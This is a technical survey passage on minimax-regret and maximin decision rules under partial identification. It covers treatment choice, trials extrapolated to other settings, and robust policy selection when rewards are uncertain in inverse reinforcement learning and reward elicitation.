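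In a 2009 lecture on what he called diversified treatment, Manski argued that planners should often think of the choice of treatment as dividing up a population, rather than as a yes or no. An investor who cannot tell which of two assets will do better holds some of each, and a planner can similarly limit the damage from a mistake by not making it for everybody. If patients are assigned at random, the two groups are also comparable, so the planner can use their results to resolve the ambiguity that led to the split and decide how to treat the next group of patients.

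The obvious objection to randomizing is that similar people get different treatments. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, mention this concern about fairness once treatments are assigned, along with the inconvenience of running two policies at once. A defender can reply that everyone had the same chance beforehand, but this may not satisfy a patient who got the worse treatment, and in some settings the law forbids such lotteries. In the example, treating everyone alike raises the largest regret from 0.24 to 0.4.

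A single coin toss for the whole population would give everyone the same treatment and have the same expected regret as the split. But if the effect is 0.6, the regret from the split is certain to be 0.24, whereas the regret from a coin that selects treatment with probability 0.6 is either 0 or 0.6. Manski's case for diversification supports the split but not the coin toss. All these calculations assume that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome, which would be wrong for a vaccine.

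### When the planner must estimate the bounds

So far the planner has known the means of 0.7 and 0.5 exactly. When the means are estimated from a sample, the bounds are uncertain too. Yata (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*, reports that Manski showed in 2007 that, in one class of problems, any unbiased estimate of the share that would be right if the bounds were known exactly is minimax regret in a finite sample.

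In the example, the interval has length 1, so the right share to treat is U, which equals ½ × 0.7 + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Suppose the planner scores each sampled person by their outcome if they had the treatment and by 1 minus their outcome if they did not, then treats a share equal to the sample's average score. That share averages 0.6 across repeated samples. Because regret is linear in the share treated, expected regret depends only on this average, and its largest value is 0.24.

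This holds for a sample of any size, even one person. If that person went untreated and had an outcome of 0, the planner would treat everyone. Few people would want to set policy this way, but expected regret gives no reason to prefer a larger sample here, because it does not measure how much the decision varies between samples.

Another common problem arises when a trial took place somewhere else. Suppose the trial's estimate Y is normally distributed around the effect μ in the trial population, with standard error σ, and the planner believes that the effect at home differs from μ by at most k. With a perfect trial the bounds would be μ − k and μ + k. If k is 0, the minimax-regret rule is to adopt the policy whenever the estimate is positive. Jörg Stoye, whose axioms for minimax regret appeared earlier, found in 2012 that this remains optimal as long as

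k ≤ √(π/2) · σ, or about 1.25σ.

For larger k, as Yata sets out the result, a minimax-regret planner can adopt the policy with probability

Φ(Y / √(2k²/π − σ²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Suppose the estimate is 0.1 and σ is also 0.1. If k is 0.1, the planner adopts the policy outright. If k is 0.2, the probability of adoption is about 79%.

To see why randomising helps, suppose that k is 0.2 and the planner follows the sign of the estimate. If μ is slightly below zero, the planner will usually reject the policy even though its effect at home might be almost 0.2. The largest expected regret is about 0.105, compared with 0.1 under Stoye's rule, so randomising gains little here. But if σ falls to 0.02, the largest expected regret from following the sign rises to about 0.16, while Stoye's rule still keeps it to 0.1. Noise in the trial makes the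 planner's choice partly random, which has some of the same effect as deliberate randomising. A more precise trial reduces this effect, so a planner who ignores partial identification can end up with a worse guarantee after collecting more data.

The figure of 0.1 is half of k, and improving the trial cannot lower it. Once σ is small enough for randomising to start, the worst case is always μ = 0, where the trial gives no information about the sign of the effect at home.

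### Yata's general threshold

Yata extends this result to many estimates at once and to unknowns as complicated as a whole curve. Write θ for everything that is unknown, L(θ) for the welfare difference between the two policies and m(θ) for the mean of the data. The main assumptions are these:

- The data are normal with known variances.
- L and m are linear in θ.
- The set of possible θ is convex, and it contains −θ whenever it contains θ.

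The analysis rests on a function that statisticians call the modulus of continuity, ω(ε). It is the largest welfare difference that is possible when the mean of the data is within ε of zero. For the trial, ω(ε) = k + ε. After rescaling the data so that every observation has the same standard deviation σ and the errors are independent, the worst case for the planner maximises

ω(ε) · Φ(−ε/σ),

which is the size of a mistake times the probability of making it. As ε grows, more is at stake but the data also point more clearly to the right policy. Starting from zero, the stakes rise at the rate ω′(0), and the probability of a mistake falls from one half at the rate φ(0)/σ, where φ(0) ≈ 0.399 is the height of the standard normal curve at its centre. The worst case therefore stays at zero, where the data are useless, if

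σ < 2φ(0) · ω(0) / ω′(0).

This is the threshold at which Yata's rule begins to randomise. With ω(0) = k and ω′(0) = 1 it gives back Stoye's condition.

The proof starts with an easier problem in which θ lies on a line segment between some point and its mirror image. Yata solves that problem for every such segment and finds the segment with the largest minimax regret. Yata then shows that one of the optimal rules for this hardest segment has no larger regret anywhere else. Since the full problem cannot be easier than any part of it, that rule is also optimal for the full problem.

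Yata applies the rule to a school-building programme in Burkina Faso. The education ministry scored 293 villages and selected the top half in each area, and the programme built schools in 132 villages. Yata considers whether it should also build in the top 20% of the villages that missed out. Nobody has observed how a new school affects enrolment in a village below the cutoff. To get bounds, Yata assumes that enrolment, with or without a school, changes by at most C for each one-point change in a village's score.

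A school costs $4,758. Using a similar programme in Indonesia as the benchmark for value for money, Yata calculates that enrolment would have to rise by 13.7 percentage points to justify building. When C is below 0.6, the minimax-regret rule prescribes not building. If building were free, it would prescribe building. From 0.6 upwards, the rule randomises between the two, and the probability of each moves towards one half as C grows. The data suggest that C is at least 0.149 but cannot give an upper limit, because that would require outcomes nobody has seen.

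Polynomial regressions, which extend a fitted curve past the cutoff, all estimate that the gain in enrolment exceeds the cost, and so favour building. The disagreement comes from the assumption about unseen outcomes. Yata also checks what happens if the planner wrongly assumes that C is 0.3. When the true value is higher, the minimax-regret rule has a lower maximum regret than a rule that follows the sign of a standard estimate (the linear one with the smallest worst-case squared error). The rule based on the standard estimate does slightly better when the true value is close to zero.

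### How little the usual criteria rule out

Statisticians often begin by discarding inadmissible rules. A rule is inadmissible if some other rule does at least as well in every possible state and better in at least one. When the trial measures the effect the planner cares about, every rule that isn't a simple cutoff on the estimate is inadmissible. But Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that every rule is admissible under partial identification, even one that adopts the policy only when the estimate lies between −3 and −2.

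The proof uses values of μ for which the effect at home could be positive or negative. A rival rule must do at least as well in both cases, but adopting more often hurts if the effect is negative, and adopting less often hurts if it is positive. So the rival must adopt equally often, on average, for every such μ. With normal data, two rules with the same average adoption rate at every mean in an open set are the same rule.

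The result also covers many other distributions, but not all. Suppose k is 1 and the trial's error is uniform between −1 and 1. An estimate above 2 then proves that μ is above 1, so the policy helps at home. Always tossing a coin is inadmissible in this case, because the planner could do better by adopting the policy when the estimate is above 2, rejecting it when the estimate is below −2, and tossing a coin only in between.

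Maximin has the opposite problem of ruling out too much. If the status quo yields 0 for certain and the new policy might do harm, a maximin planner can do no better than keep the status quo, whatever the trial shows. The person in Savage's example likewise discards the ladder whatever the test shows. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that this result holds for the planner whenever the status quo's worst outcome can occur in a state where the new policy is no better.

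The first example differs because the planner there took the worst case after learning the observed means, so the maximin choice to treat everyone could depend on the data. If the planner takes the worst case before seeing the sample, the possible populations include one in which everyone has an outcome of 0 with or without treatment. Every rule then has the same worst outcome, so maximin ranks them all equally.

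Minimax regret does use the data, but it can have infinitely many solutions. Montiel Olea and colleagues show this under Yata's assumptions when the bounds are wide enough relative to the noise (and when some other mean of the data would allow a larger effect than a mean of zero does). For the trial, a second solution besides Stoye's is to adopt with a probability that rises in a straight line:

- 0 if Y is below −ρ
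- (Y + ρ) / 2ρ if Y is between −ρ and ρ
- 1 if Y is above ρ

Here ρ is the positive solution of ρ = k(1 − 2Φ(−ρ/σ)), and it is always below k. Any weighted average of this rule and Stoye's is also optimal. If the upper bound also changes smoothly with the means, a rule that adopts the treatment outright whenever a weighted sum of the estimates passes a cutoff cannot be minimax-regret optimal.

Even if lotteries were banned, a planner could use irrelevant variation in the data, such as the last decimal places of an estimate, in place of a coin toss. The resulting rule would be close to optimal in theory, but it would adopt the policy at some estimates and reject it at slightly higher ones.

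Montiel Olea and colleagues therefore look for the solution that randomises over the smallest range of estimates. Among rules that are symmetric, rise with the relevant weighted sum of estimates and are steepest in the middle, this is the straight-line rule. It randomises only when the estimated bounds, Y − k and Y + k, lie on either side of zero, whereas Stoye's rule always leaves some chance of the opposite choice. As σ shrinks to zero, ρ approaches k and the straight-line rule turns into Manski's share, (μ + k) / 2k. Stoye's rule has the same largest regret but does not turn into Manski's share.

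### Two trials and a neighbouring country

One application uses figures based on an earlier study by Ishihara and Kitagawa. A country is considering a policy that two others have tried. On a measure of how countries differ, the nearer one is at a distance of 7.5, and its estimate of the policy's effect has a standard error of 3.9. The other is at 7.9, with a standard error of 2.4. The planner assumes that the effect changes by at most 2.5 per unit of distance, so the effect at home is within 18.75 of the effect in the nearer country. This bound is far above the threshold of 1.25 × 3.9 ≈ 4.9, so the planner has to randomise.

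Both optimal rules use only the nearer country's estimate. If it is 10, the straight-line rule adopts the policy with probability 77% and Stoye's with 76%. If it is 18.75, the probabilities are 100% and 90%. The largest expected regret is about 9.4 under either rule, compared with about 12.5 for a planner who follows the sign of the estimate. Both rules ignore the other country even though it is almost as close and its estimate is much more precise. When the limit on differences between countries is this loose, a little extra distance matters more than precision in the worst case.

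To choose between rules with the same largest regret, Montiel Olea and colleagues propose comparing their profiled regret, which is the largest expected regret at each value of the nearer country's true effect. At an effect of 18.75, it is about 1.6 for the straight-line rule and 3.9 for Stoye's, and the ratio of the first to the second shrinks as the effect moves away from zero. The straight-line rule has the smaller profiled regret almost everywhere in this example, although Stoye's can be slightly better near zero for other parameter values. A planner who cares only about minimax regret should be indifferent between the two rules. Most planners probably would not be, because one of the rules has lower regret when the situation is not the worst possible.

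The straight-line rule also shows how far an assumption can be wrong before a planner should hedge. Suppose a study estimates that a policy has a positive effect of one standard error, and hidden differences between the groups could bias that estimate by up to k standard errors in either direction. Under the usual approach, a planner stops trusting the sign of the estimate once k exceeds 1, because the true effect could then be negative. Under minimax regret, adopting the policy outright remains optimal for k up to about 1.46.

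### Other ways to count the loss

The one-person sample showed that expected regret ignores how much the decision varies across samples. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023), in *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*, square the regret before averaging, so that a 10% risk of losing 1 counts for more than a certain loss of 0.1. For the trial with a known k, the share that minimises the largest mean square regret is

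exp(2a*Y/σ) / (1 + exp(2a*Y/σ)),

where a* depends on k/σ. It is about 1.23 when k is 0 and falls towards 0 as k grows. The formula is the probability that the effect is positive under the least favourable prior. This prior puts half its weight on a trial effect of a*σ, with k added for the effect at home, and half on the mirror image of that point. Unlike the least favourable prior for Stoye's randomised rule, it leaves the planner something to learn from the trial.

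The table below compares the rules for an estimate of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.1. The column for known bounds applies Manski's formula to a trial effect of exactly 0.1.

| k | Known bounds | Stoye's rule | Straight-line rule | Mean square regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 79% | 77% | 72% |
| 0.4 | 63% | 63% | 63% | 62% |

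Under mean square regret, the planner always splits the population, even when k is 0, because a single sample can favor the worse treatment by chance. The rules differ most when sampling error is the main problem. They barely differ when the main problem is partial identification, and with very wide bounds they all approach an even split.

Cui considers whether to judge options by the difference between their payoffs or by the payoffs themselves. One arm of a slot machine pays between 0.1 and 0.8, and the other pays between 0.3 and 0.5. Someone who knows only that the second arm's advantage lies between −0.5 and 0.4 would probably pull the first. Someone who sees both ranges might prefer the second, which guarantees 0.3 instead of 0.1. Minimax regret requires only the range of the difference, while maximin requires each arm's range. Under minimax regret, a player who can randomise would pull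 the second arm with probability 0.4/0.9, about 44%. Cui concludes that no rule is best for everyone, because a rule that is optimal by one standard can fail another.

Cui also describes a paradox in which ignoring personal characteristics leads to a better result than using them. Using them improves a decision only if they reveal enough about whether the treatment helps or harms. Suppose the effect lies between −0.4 and 0.6 for one half of a population and between −0.6 and 0.4 for the other. A planner who must give each group a single treatment and wants the smallest worst-case regret treats only the first half. If the true effects are −0.3 and 0.3, treating nobody or treating everybody would have been better.

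Other econometricians separate what the data can reveal from what they can't. As Yata describes it, D'Adamo and the team of Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide first work out the largest regret over the bounds for each possible value of the identified quantity, and only then deal with sampling error. Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide take the worst case over the unidentified part and average over the identified part. In symbols, they minimise

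average over μ of E[largest regret over all effects compatible with μ],

where the expectation is over samples. Giacomini and Kitagawa divide the problem in the same place when they build sets of priors.

In the trial with k = 0.2, an estimate of 0.1 and a standard error of 0.1, a planner who starts with a flat prior on μ ends with a normal posterior centered on 0.1. Averaged over this posterior, the largest regret is about 0.11 if the planner adopts the policy and 0.30 if not, so the planner adopts it. The estimate makes μ = 0 less likely, so that case influences the decision less than in Stoye's calculation, where it remains the worst case even after an encouraging estimate. However, the guarantee now depends on a prior for μ. This dependence usually fades with enough data, because the data identify μ, so the criterion seems a sensible compromise when samples are large.

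### What carries over to rewards

Manski's formula applies directly when a designer is choosing between two policies and can mix them. Return is linear in the reward, so a convex feasible set gives an interval for the difference in return, just as missing outcomes give an interval for a treatment effect. In Lazzati and Metelli's road simulation, the advantage of always steering right over always steering left ranged from −0.62 to 1.02. If these were the only two policies, the minimax-regret choice would be to steer right in 1.02/1.64, or about 62%, of trips. The largest regret would be about 0.39, compared with 0.62 for always steering right. Under the true reward, the mixture's return is about 0.15 lower than that of the better policy. A company with many cars could split the fleet, but it would learn nothing about the reward from doing so unless passengers reported how they liked their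 trips.

The result that every rule is admissible also seems to hold when choosing between two policies. Its general version requires only that no two different rules have the same average behaviour under all the relevant data distributions. This condition is met, for instance, if a person makes a set number of independent judgements on each of several fixed pairs of trajectories and the choice probabilities can vary freely. The result does not hold as stated for three or more policies, because a policy that does worse than another under every reward the model allows is inadmissible.

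The maximin result doesn't depend on normal data either. If doing nothing has a return of 0 under every reward and some reward in the model makes acting harmful, a designer who takes the worst case before seeing any feedback can never improve on doing nothing. The designer can avoid this problem, as Manski's planner did, by taking the worst case over only the rewards that remain feasible after the feedback.

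The thresholds for randomising apply less widely. Yata's theorem covers a choice between two policies when a person rates trajectories on a numerical scale with normal errors of known size, because the mean ratings are linear in the reward and subtracting one half from rewards between 0 and 1 makes them a symmetric set. With many Bradley-Terry comparisons, the estimated log-odds are approximately normal around the gap in returns, so the same reasoning should hold approximately. The theorem doesn't cover demonstrations from an optimal expert, because a small change in the reward can switch the expert to an entirely different policy. Most reward-learning problems also involve far more than two policies, a case Yata leaves to future work. None of these theorems shows when a designer should start to randomise among thousands of policies, or what happens if the transition probabilities are also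 estimates.

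## Guarding against every reward the data allow (2000–2024)

The first algorithms for reward learning picked one reward from the feasible set and ignored the rest. Researchers in the field began using worst-case rules after 2004, first to imitate an expert and later to plan with an incomplete reward.

### Picking one reward

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the difficulty in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which characterises all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward an agent can expect after taking action a in state s and following the expert from then on. A discount factor γ below 1 shrinks each reward a little more for every step of delay, so the total stays finite even if the task has no fixed end. The expert is optimal exactly when

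Q(s, expert's action) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and action a.

For a fixed expert and environment, Q is linear in the reward, so these are linear inequalities in the reward. The zero reward satisfies them for every policy, so it is consistent with any behaviour and gives no basis for predicting one.

Ng and Russell therefore looked for a reward under which the expert's actions stand out. With a limit on the size of each reward, their heuristic maximises

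Σ [Q(s, expert's action) − Q(s, best other action)] − λ Σ |r|,

where the first sum runs over states. The first term steers the search away from the zero reward. The second favours simple rewards with many zeros, and λ sets the balance between the two.

In the driver example, suppose the footage shows only late trips, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and λ is below 1. The heuristic gives 1 to driving fast when late and 0 to the other three entries. Both actions then score 0 on an unhurried day, so the optimiser can return either, and each has a regret of 1 under one of the driver's two possible rewards. The footage doesn't support the zeros for unhurried trips, which come from the heuristic's preference for simple rewards.

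In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed using entropy, a measure of randomness, to choose among the probability distributions over trajectories that match the expert's average features (such as miles of motorway and number of turns). Their method selects the distribution with the highest entropy. When each action has only one possible outcome, the probability of a trajectory is then proportional to exp(return), and the algorithm adjusts the weight on each feature until the predicted averages match the observed ones. This is a sensible way to predict what the same drivers will do on the same roads, because it adds no assumptions about regularities beyond the observed averages. But if no route in the data had tolls, any weight on tolls fits equally well, so a planner who uses the learned weights in a city with toll roads is relying on a toll weight that the data did not constrain.

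Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced, keeps a probability distribution over rewards instead of selecting one. The methods in the rest of this section use no probabilities and search for a policy that does tolerably well under every reward in a set.

### Matching the expert, and beating the expert

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave up on recovering the reward. They assume that it is a weighted sum of known features, r = w · φ, and that the weight vector w has length at most 1. Let μ(π) be the expected discounted feature totals of policy π and μ(E) those of the expert. Then the gap between their returns satisfies

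|w · μ(π) − w · μ(E)| ≤ ‖μ(π) − μ(E)‖,

so a policy whose totals are within ε of the expert's has a return within ε of the expert's whatever w is. To find such a policy, the algorithm alternates between guessing a reward and planning for it:

1. Start with any policy.
2. Find the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If the margin is at most ε, stop. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

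When the algorithm stops, some mixture of the collected policies has feature totals within ε of the expert's. The number of demonstrations needed grows with the number of features, not the number of states, which made the method practical for large environments.

A policy that matches the expert also copies the expert's mistakes. Umar Syed and Robert Schapire avoided this in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007) by using one more piece of knowledge, namely which direction is good for each feature. If every feature is something people want more of (or at least do not mind), the weights are nonnegative, and one can scale them to sum to 1. The objective is to

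choose π to maximise min [w · μ(π) − w · μ(E)],

where the minimum runs over all such w and π may be a mixture. This is maximin applied to the advantage over the expert. The optimal value is never negative, because copying the expert secures an advantage of 0 under every w.

Suppose the features are speed and safety, and two policies are available besides the expert's.

| Policy | Speed | Safety | Lead over expert on speed | Lead over expert on safety |
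|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Careful | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Fast 40%, careful 60% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The fast and careful policies each score below the expert on one feature, so neither is safe to choose alone. The mixture scores above the expert on both, so its return exceeds the expert's by 0.14 however the person weighs speed against safety.

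Syed and Schapire find the mixture with multiplicative weights, a standard method for playing a zero-sum game repeatedly:

1. Give every feature the same weight.
2. Compute the best policy for the current weights and its feature totals.
3. Multiply each feature's weight by β raised to the power of the policy's lead over the expert on that feature, after rescaling the leads to lie between 0 and 1. Here β is slightly below 1. Then rescale the weights to sum to 1.
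4. Repeat for T rounds, and deploy one of the T policies at random.

In the example, equal weights favour the fast policy. Because that policy has a large lead on speed, the algorithm then reduces the weight on speed, and once the weight falls below 0.4 the careful policy becomes the best response. Over many rounds, the fast policy is chosen about 40% of the time. With k features and T rounds, the shortfall from the best possible guarantee is of order √(ln k / T), so a thousand features require only about three times as many rounds as ten features for the same bound.

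Syed and Schapire's method can improve on the expert only if the signs of the weights are known. If w may point in any direction, as in Abbeel and Ng's version, the worst advantage of a policy is −‖μ(π) − μ(E)‖, and the best one can do is match the expert exactly. The expert must also be suboptimal for every admissible w, contrary to the usual assumption of inverse reinforcement learning that the expert is optimal. If the expert is optimal for some admissible w, no policy has a positive advantage under that w, and the value of the game is 0.

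The objective subtracts the expert's return, so adding a constant to the reward at every step has no effect. This removes one of the objections to ordinary maximin. But the expert may be a poor benchmark in a new environment, and sometimes there is no expert.

### Minimax regret over a polytope of rewards

In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012, first published in 2009), Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier use the best policy for the true reward as the benchmark. They start from the problem that rewards are hard to specify, because people struggle to turn preferences into exact numbers, there may be hundreds of states and actions to score, and it is easy to confuse a state's reward with the value of the states it leads to. The user therefore gives only partial information, such as upper and lower bounds, and the system works with the rewards consistent with that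 information.

The feasible set is a bounded polytope, meaning that finitely many linear inequalities, Cr ≤ d, define it. They can come from bounds, from answers to questions or from observed behaviour. If f is the chosen policy's occupancy, g is a rival's occupancy and both are discounted, the problem is

min over f of max over g and r of (r · g − r · f).

In this description, an adversary picks the reward that maximizes the regret of f and the policy that is optimal under that reward. For a fixed f, regret is a convex function of r, so its maximum lies at a corner of the polytope. But the polytope can have very many corners. For example, if fifty rewards each have separate upper and lower bounds, it has 2⁵⁰ corners, about a quadrillion.

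Regan and Boutilier avoid listing them by solving two smaller problems in turn. The first, the master problem, is a linear program:

minimise δ subject to r · g − r · f ≤ δ for every pair (g, r) on a short list,

where f must also be a valid occupancy. The second problem takes the resulting f and finds the pair (g, r) with the largest regret over the whole polytope. If this regret is no larger than δ, then f is optimal. Otherwise the pair joins the list and the master problem runs again.

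The four policies from the table of returns under r1 and r2 illustrate the procedure. Suppose it starts with policy A and an empty list. A's largest regret is 8, under r2, where B is best, so the pair (r2, B) goes on the list. The master problem then returns B, with δ equal to 0. B's largest regret is 10, under r1, where A is best, so (r1, A) is added. With both pairs on the list, the master problem returns a mixture of C and A, with δ equal to 32/9. The mixture's largest regret over all rewards is also 32/9, so the procedure stops. At each round, the minimax regret lies between the master problem's δ and the largest regret just found, so a user who runs out of time knows how far from optimal the current policy could be.

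Finding the worst pair takes the most computation. The term r · g multiplies two unknowns, so the problem is not linear and can have many local optima. Regan and Boutilier rewrite it as a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each state-action pair has a variable equal to 1 if the adversary takes that action in that state and 0 otherwise. Further constraints make each state's value equal the Q-value of the chosen action.

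Dynamic programming, the usual shortcut in reinforcement learning, does not help here because it solves a task backwards, one step at a time, and so can assume a different worst-case reward at each step. Suppose an agent chooses a road at each of two steps. Road X has a reward of 0.5, and road Y has an unknown reward y between 0 and 1, the same at both steps. An agent that takes Y and then X has a regret of at most 0.5, which it reaches if y is 0, because X would have been better at the first step, or if y is 1, because Y would have been better at the second. Finding the worst case separately at each step would set y to 0 at the first step and to 1 at the second, giving a regret of 1. Taking the same road twice would also give 1, so this method would miss the advantage of trying both. The linear and mixed-integer programs avoid this error because they use a single reward for the whole task.

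Even with those programs, only small problems could be solved exactly. A faster approximation drops the whole-number requirement. The reward it finds is still feasible, so the result is a lower bound on regret, but the two-problem procedure may no longer reach the exact answer. On random test problems, the average error in minimax regret was well under 10%.

### Asking the questions that reduce regret

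If minimax regret is too high, the system can ask the user for more information. Regan and Boutilier use yes-or-no questions such as "Is r(s, a) at least b?" If rewards are scaled from 0 to 1, the question for b = 0.6 amounts to asking whether the user would rather have this outcome for certain than a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst. Each question sets b to the midpoint of the current interval for r(s, a), so either answer halves the interval.

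One way to choose the question is to ask about the reward with the widest interval. Another, the current-solution strategy, is to multiply each interval's width by the occupancy of its state-action pair, under either the chosen policy or the adversary's, and ask about the reward with the largest product. This avoids questions about rewards that neither policy collects, which cannot affect the current regret.

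The main tests used 20 random decision processes, each with ten states and five actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. The researchers drew the true rewards uniformly from a fixed range, placed an interval of random width around each one and simulated a user who answers correctly. They combined each decision rule, maximin or minimax regret, with each way of choosing questions.

Minimax regret with the current-solution strategy reached a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. The policy was close to optimal after fewer than 50 questions, less than one per unknown reward, although proving it took longer. By the end, the reward intervals still had 67.8% of their original total length. Asking about the widest interval instead reduced this to 15.6%, but regret fell more slowly. Under the current-solution strategy, most state-action pairs received no questions, while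 a few important ones received up to eight.

A second test was to divide three units of computing resource between two servers as demand changed. It had 90 states and ten actions, giving 900 state-action pairs. Each server had to run computationally intensive simulations to work out the value of an allocation. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the pairs on average. The same strategy combined with maximin covered about 68%.

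### Maximin and minimax regret on the same problem

The feasible sets in these tests consisted of a separate interval for each reward, which simplifies maximin. Because occupancies are never negative, every policy's return is lowest when every reward is at its lower bound. Maximin therefore reduces to planning with the lower bounds as the rewards, and the upper bounds have no effect.

Suppose road X has a reward between 0.3 and 0.4 and road Y has one between 0.2 and 1. A maximin planner takes X because X's lowest possible reward is higher, but this could forgo up to 0.7. Always taking Y would forgo at most 0.2. A minimax-regret planner who can randomise takes Y on 7/9 of trips, which lowers the largest expected regret to about 0.16.

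The difference also affects what the system learns. The current-solution strategy for maximin uses the occupancy of the maximin policy, so the system asks about X and never about Y, even if it already knows X's reward exactly. Under minimax regret, the system asks whether Y is worth at least 0.6, and if the answer is yes, it can choose without asking anything else.

This may explain the most surprising result in Regan and Boutilier's tests. Except in the first few rounds, minimax regret with current-solution questions gave a higher worst-case return than the procedures designed to maximise it. Its questions provided more information about the rewards that matter, which outweighed the disadvantage of minimising regret instead of maximising worst-case return. The minimax-regret policies also had much lower regret under the true reward.

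The evidence supports minimax regret for planners who can ask questions, but the test conditions suited it. With 50 independent intervals and true rewards drawn at random, the rewards would almost never all be near their lower bounds, which is the case maximin guards against. None of the outcomes was ruinous. The baselines also left out planning with the midpoint of every interval, an obvious alternative that takes little computation and might have done well under the true reward too, though without a guarantee. Real users also make mistakes, and a single wrong answer would permanently exclude the true reward.

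### Why the computation is hard

Huan Xu and Shie Mannor proved in 2009 that computing a minimax-regret policy for uncertain rewards is NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on all such problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Computing a maximin policy requires only solving a pair of linear programs repeatedly.

Later work looked for problems where the difficulty is manageable. Regan and Boutilier's *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (2010) calls a policy nondominated if it is optimal for at least one feasible reward. The adversary needs only these policies, because regret compares the chosen policy with the best one for some feasible reward. If a list of them is available, one small linear program per policy can replace the mixed-integer program. This cut computing time roughly tenfold on problems with three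 to seven states.

The algorithm starts the list with one policy that is optimal for some reward. For every policy on the list, it then checks whether changing the first action in one state would beat every listed policy under some feasible reward. If so, it adds the best policy for that reward. Its running time is polynomial in the length of the finished list, so the hardness result applies to problems where the list is enormous. In averages over 20 random problems with 64 states, the length depended mostly on the number of unknown reward parameters.

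| Reward parameters | Nondominated policies | Time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, sped up the search by using Ng and Russell's inequalities to describe the region of the feasible set where each nondominated policy is optimal. Each boundary of a region is shared with another policy's region. The algorithm crosses each boundary, finds the best policy on the other side and repeats until it finds no new regions. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of policies. In experiments it was orders of magnitude faster, though the list of nondominated policies it produces is just as long.

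A partial list of policies is often good enough. If, for every feasible reward, the list contains a policy within ε of optimal, then the policy chosen using the list has a maximum regret at most 2ε above the minimum. In problems with 256 states and six reward parameters, about 500 policies brought the relative error in minimax regret below 2%. Finding them took under two hours, but each minimax calculation after that took less than half a second, fast enough to run during a conversation with a user.

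In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier went on to revise the list of policies after each answer. An answer shrinks the feasible set, so some policies are no longer optimal for any remaining reward, and the system can replace them with better ones. They tested this on a model of a device that helps people with dementia wash their hands by prompting them, more or less intrusively, or calling a carer. Twelve reward parameters described how a carer might weigh finishing the task against delay and intrusion.

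The researchers limited the list to fewer than 5% of the nondominated policies so that each calculation took at most a second. With a fixed list, the bound on regret stalled at 18% of its starting value after about 40 simulated questions. When the system revised the list during ten-second pauses for the user's answers, it found the optimal policy after about 60 questions. It reduced the bound to 20% of its starting value after about 12 questions, compared with 35 for the fixed list.

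### Maximin on unfamiliar ground

Maximin remained attractive for tasks where a mistake could be dangerous. In *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018), Jessie Huang and colleagues look for the policy whose worst return, over all rewards consistent with an expert's demonstrations, is highest. They give two algorithms for finding it. The first is exact and uses the ellipsoid method, which encloses the solution in a region and repeatedly cuts away a part that cannot contain it. The second resembles "follow the perturbed leader", a technique for repeated games in which a player responds to the opponent's past moves plus some random noise. In their experiments on discrete and continuous problems, the trained agent imitated the expert in familiar states and avoided states that might be harmful. Similar pessimism later became common in learning from human comparisons.

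Suppose an expert has always chosen tarmac over grass, and the new environment also contains mud, which never appeared in the demonstrations. Let each surface have a reward between −1 and 1, and fix tarmac at 0. The reward for grass then lies between −1 and 0, and the reward for mud could be anything from −1 to 1. Maximin stays on the tarmac, because driving on mud could bring a loss. Minimax regret splits the trips evenly between tarmac and mud, with a largest regret of ½. If the "mud" could be a swamp where the vehicle would sink, maximin is the better rule, since few people would want to drive through it on half the trips.

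But this caution depends on treating tarmac as the zero point. Suppose mud is fixed at 0 and tarmac lies between −1 and 1, with grass still no better than tarmac. The advantage of mud over tarmac again ranges from −1 to 1, and the demonstrations fit just as well. Yet maximin now sends every vehicle into the mud, because tarmac, the familiar surface, could be worth −1, while mud is always worth 0. Minimax regret still gives an even split. A designer who relies on maximin to avoid the unfamiliar therefore has to make sure that familiar outcomes are scored as acceptable, and an optimal expert's demonstrations do not provide that information.

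Ng and Russell's zero reward causes a related problem for maximin. If the feasible set contains every nonnegative reward that makes the expert optimal, it contains the zero reward, so every policy has a worst return of 0 and maximin ranks them all equally. Maximin can distinguish between policies only after some normalisation excludes such rewards. Minimax regret doesn't need this normalisation, because every policy has zero regret under the zero reward, so that reward never determines the worst case.

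### Training a policy against an antagonist

The planning methods of Regan and Boutilier need the transition probabilities and a manageable list of inequalities. Weichao Zhou and Wenchao Li tried to bring minimax regret to neural networks. Zhou and Li (2023), in *PAGAR*, short for Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward, build a set of rewards from demonstrations and train a policy to have low regret under all of them. The method gives every candidate reward a score, which in its simplest form is

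score(r) = return of the demonstrations under r − highest return of any policy under r.

It keeps every reward whose score is at least δ. The score is never positive, and setting δ = −t keeps the rewards under which the expert is within t of optimal. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning keeps only the reward with the highest score.

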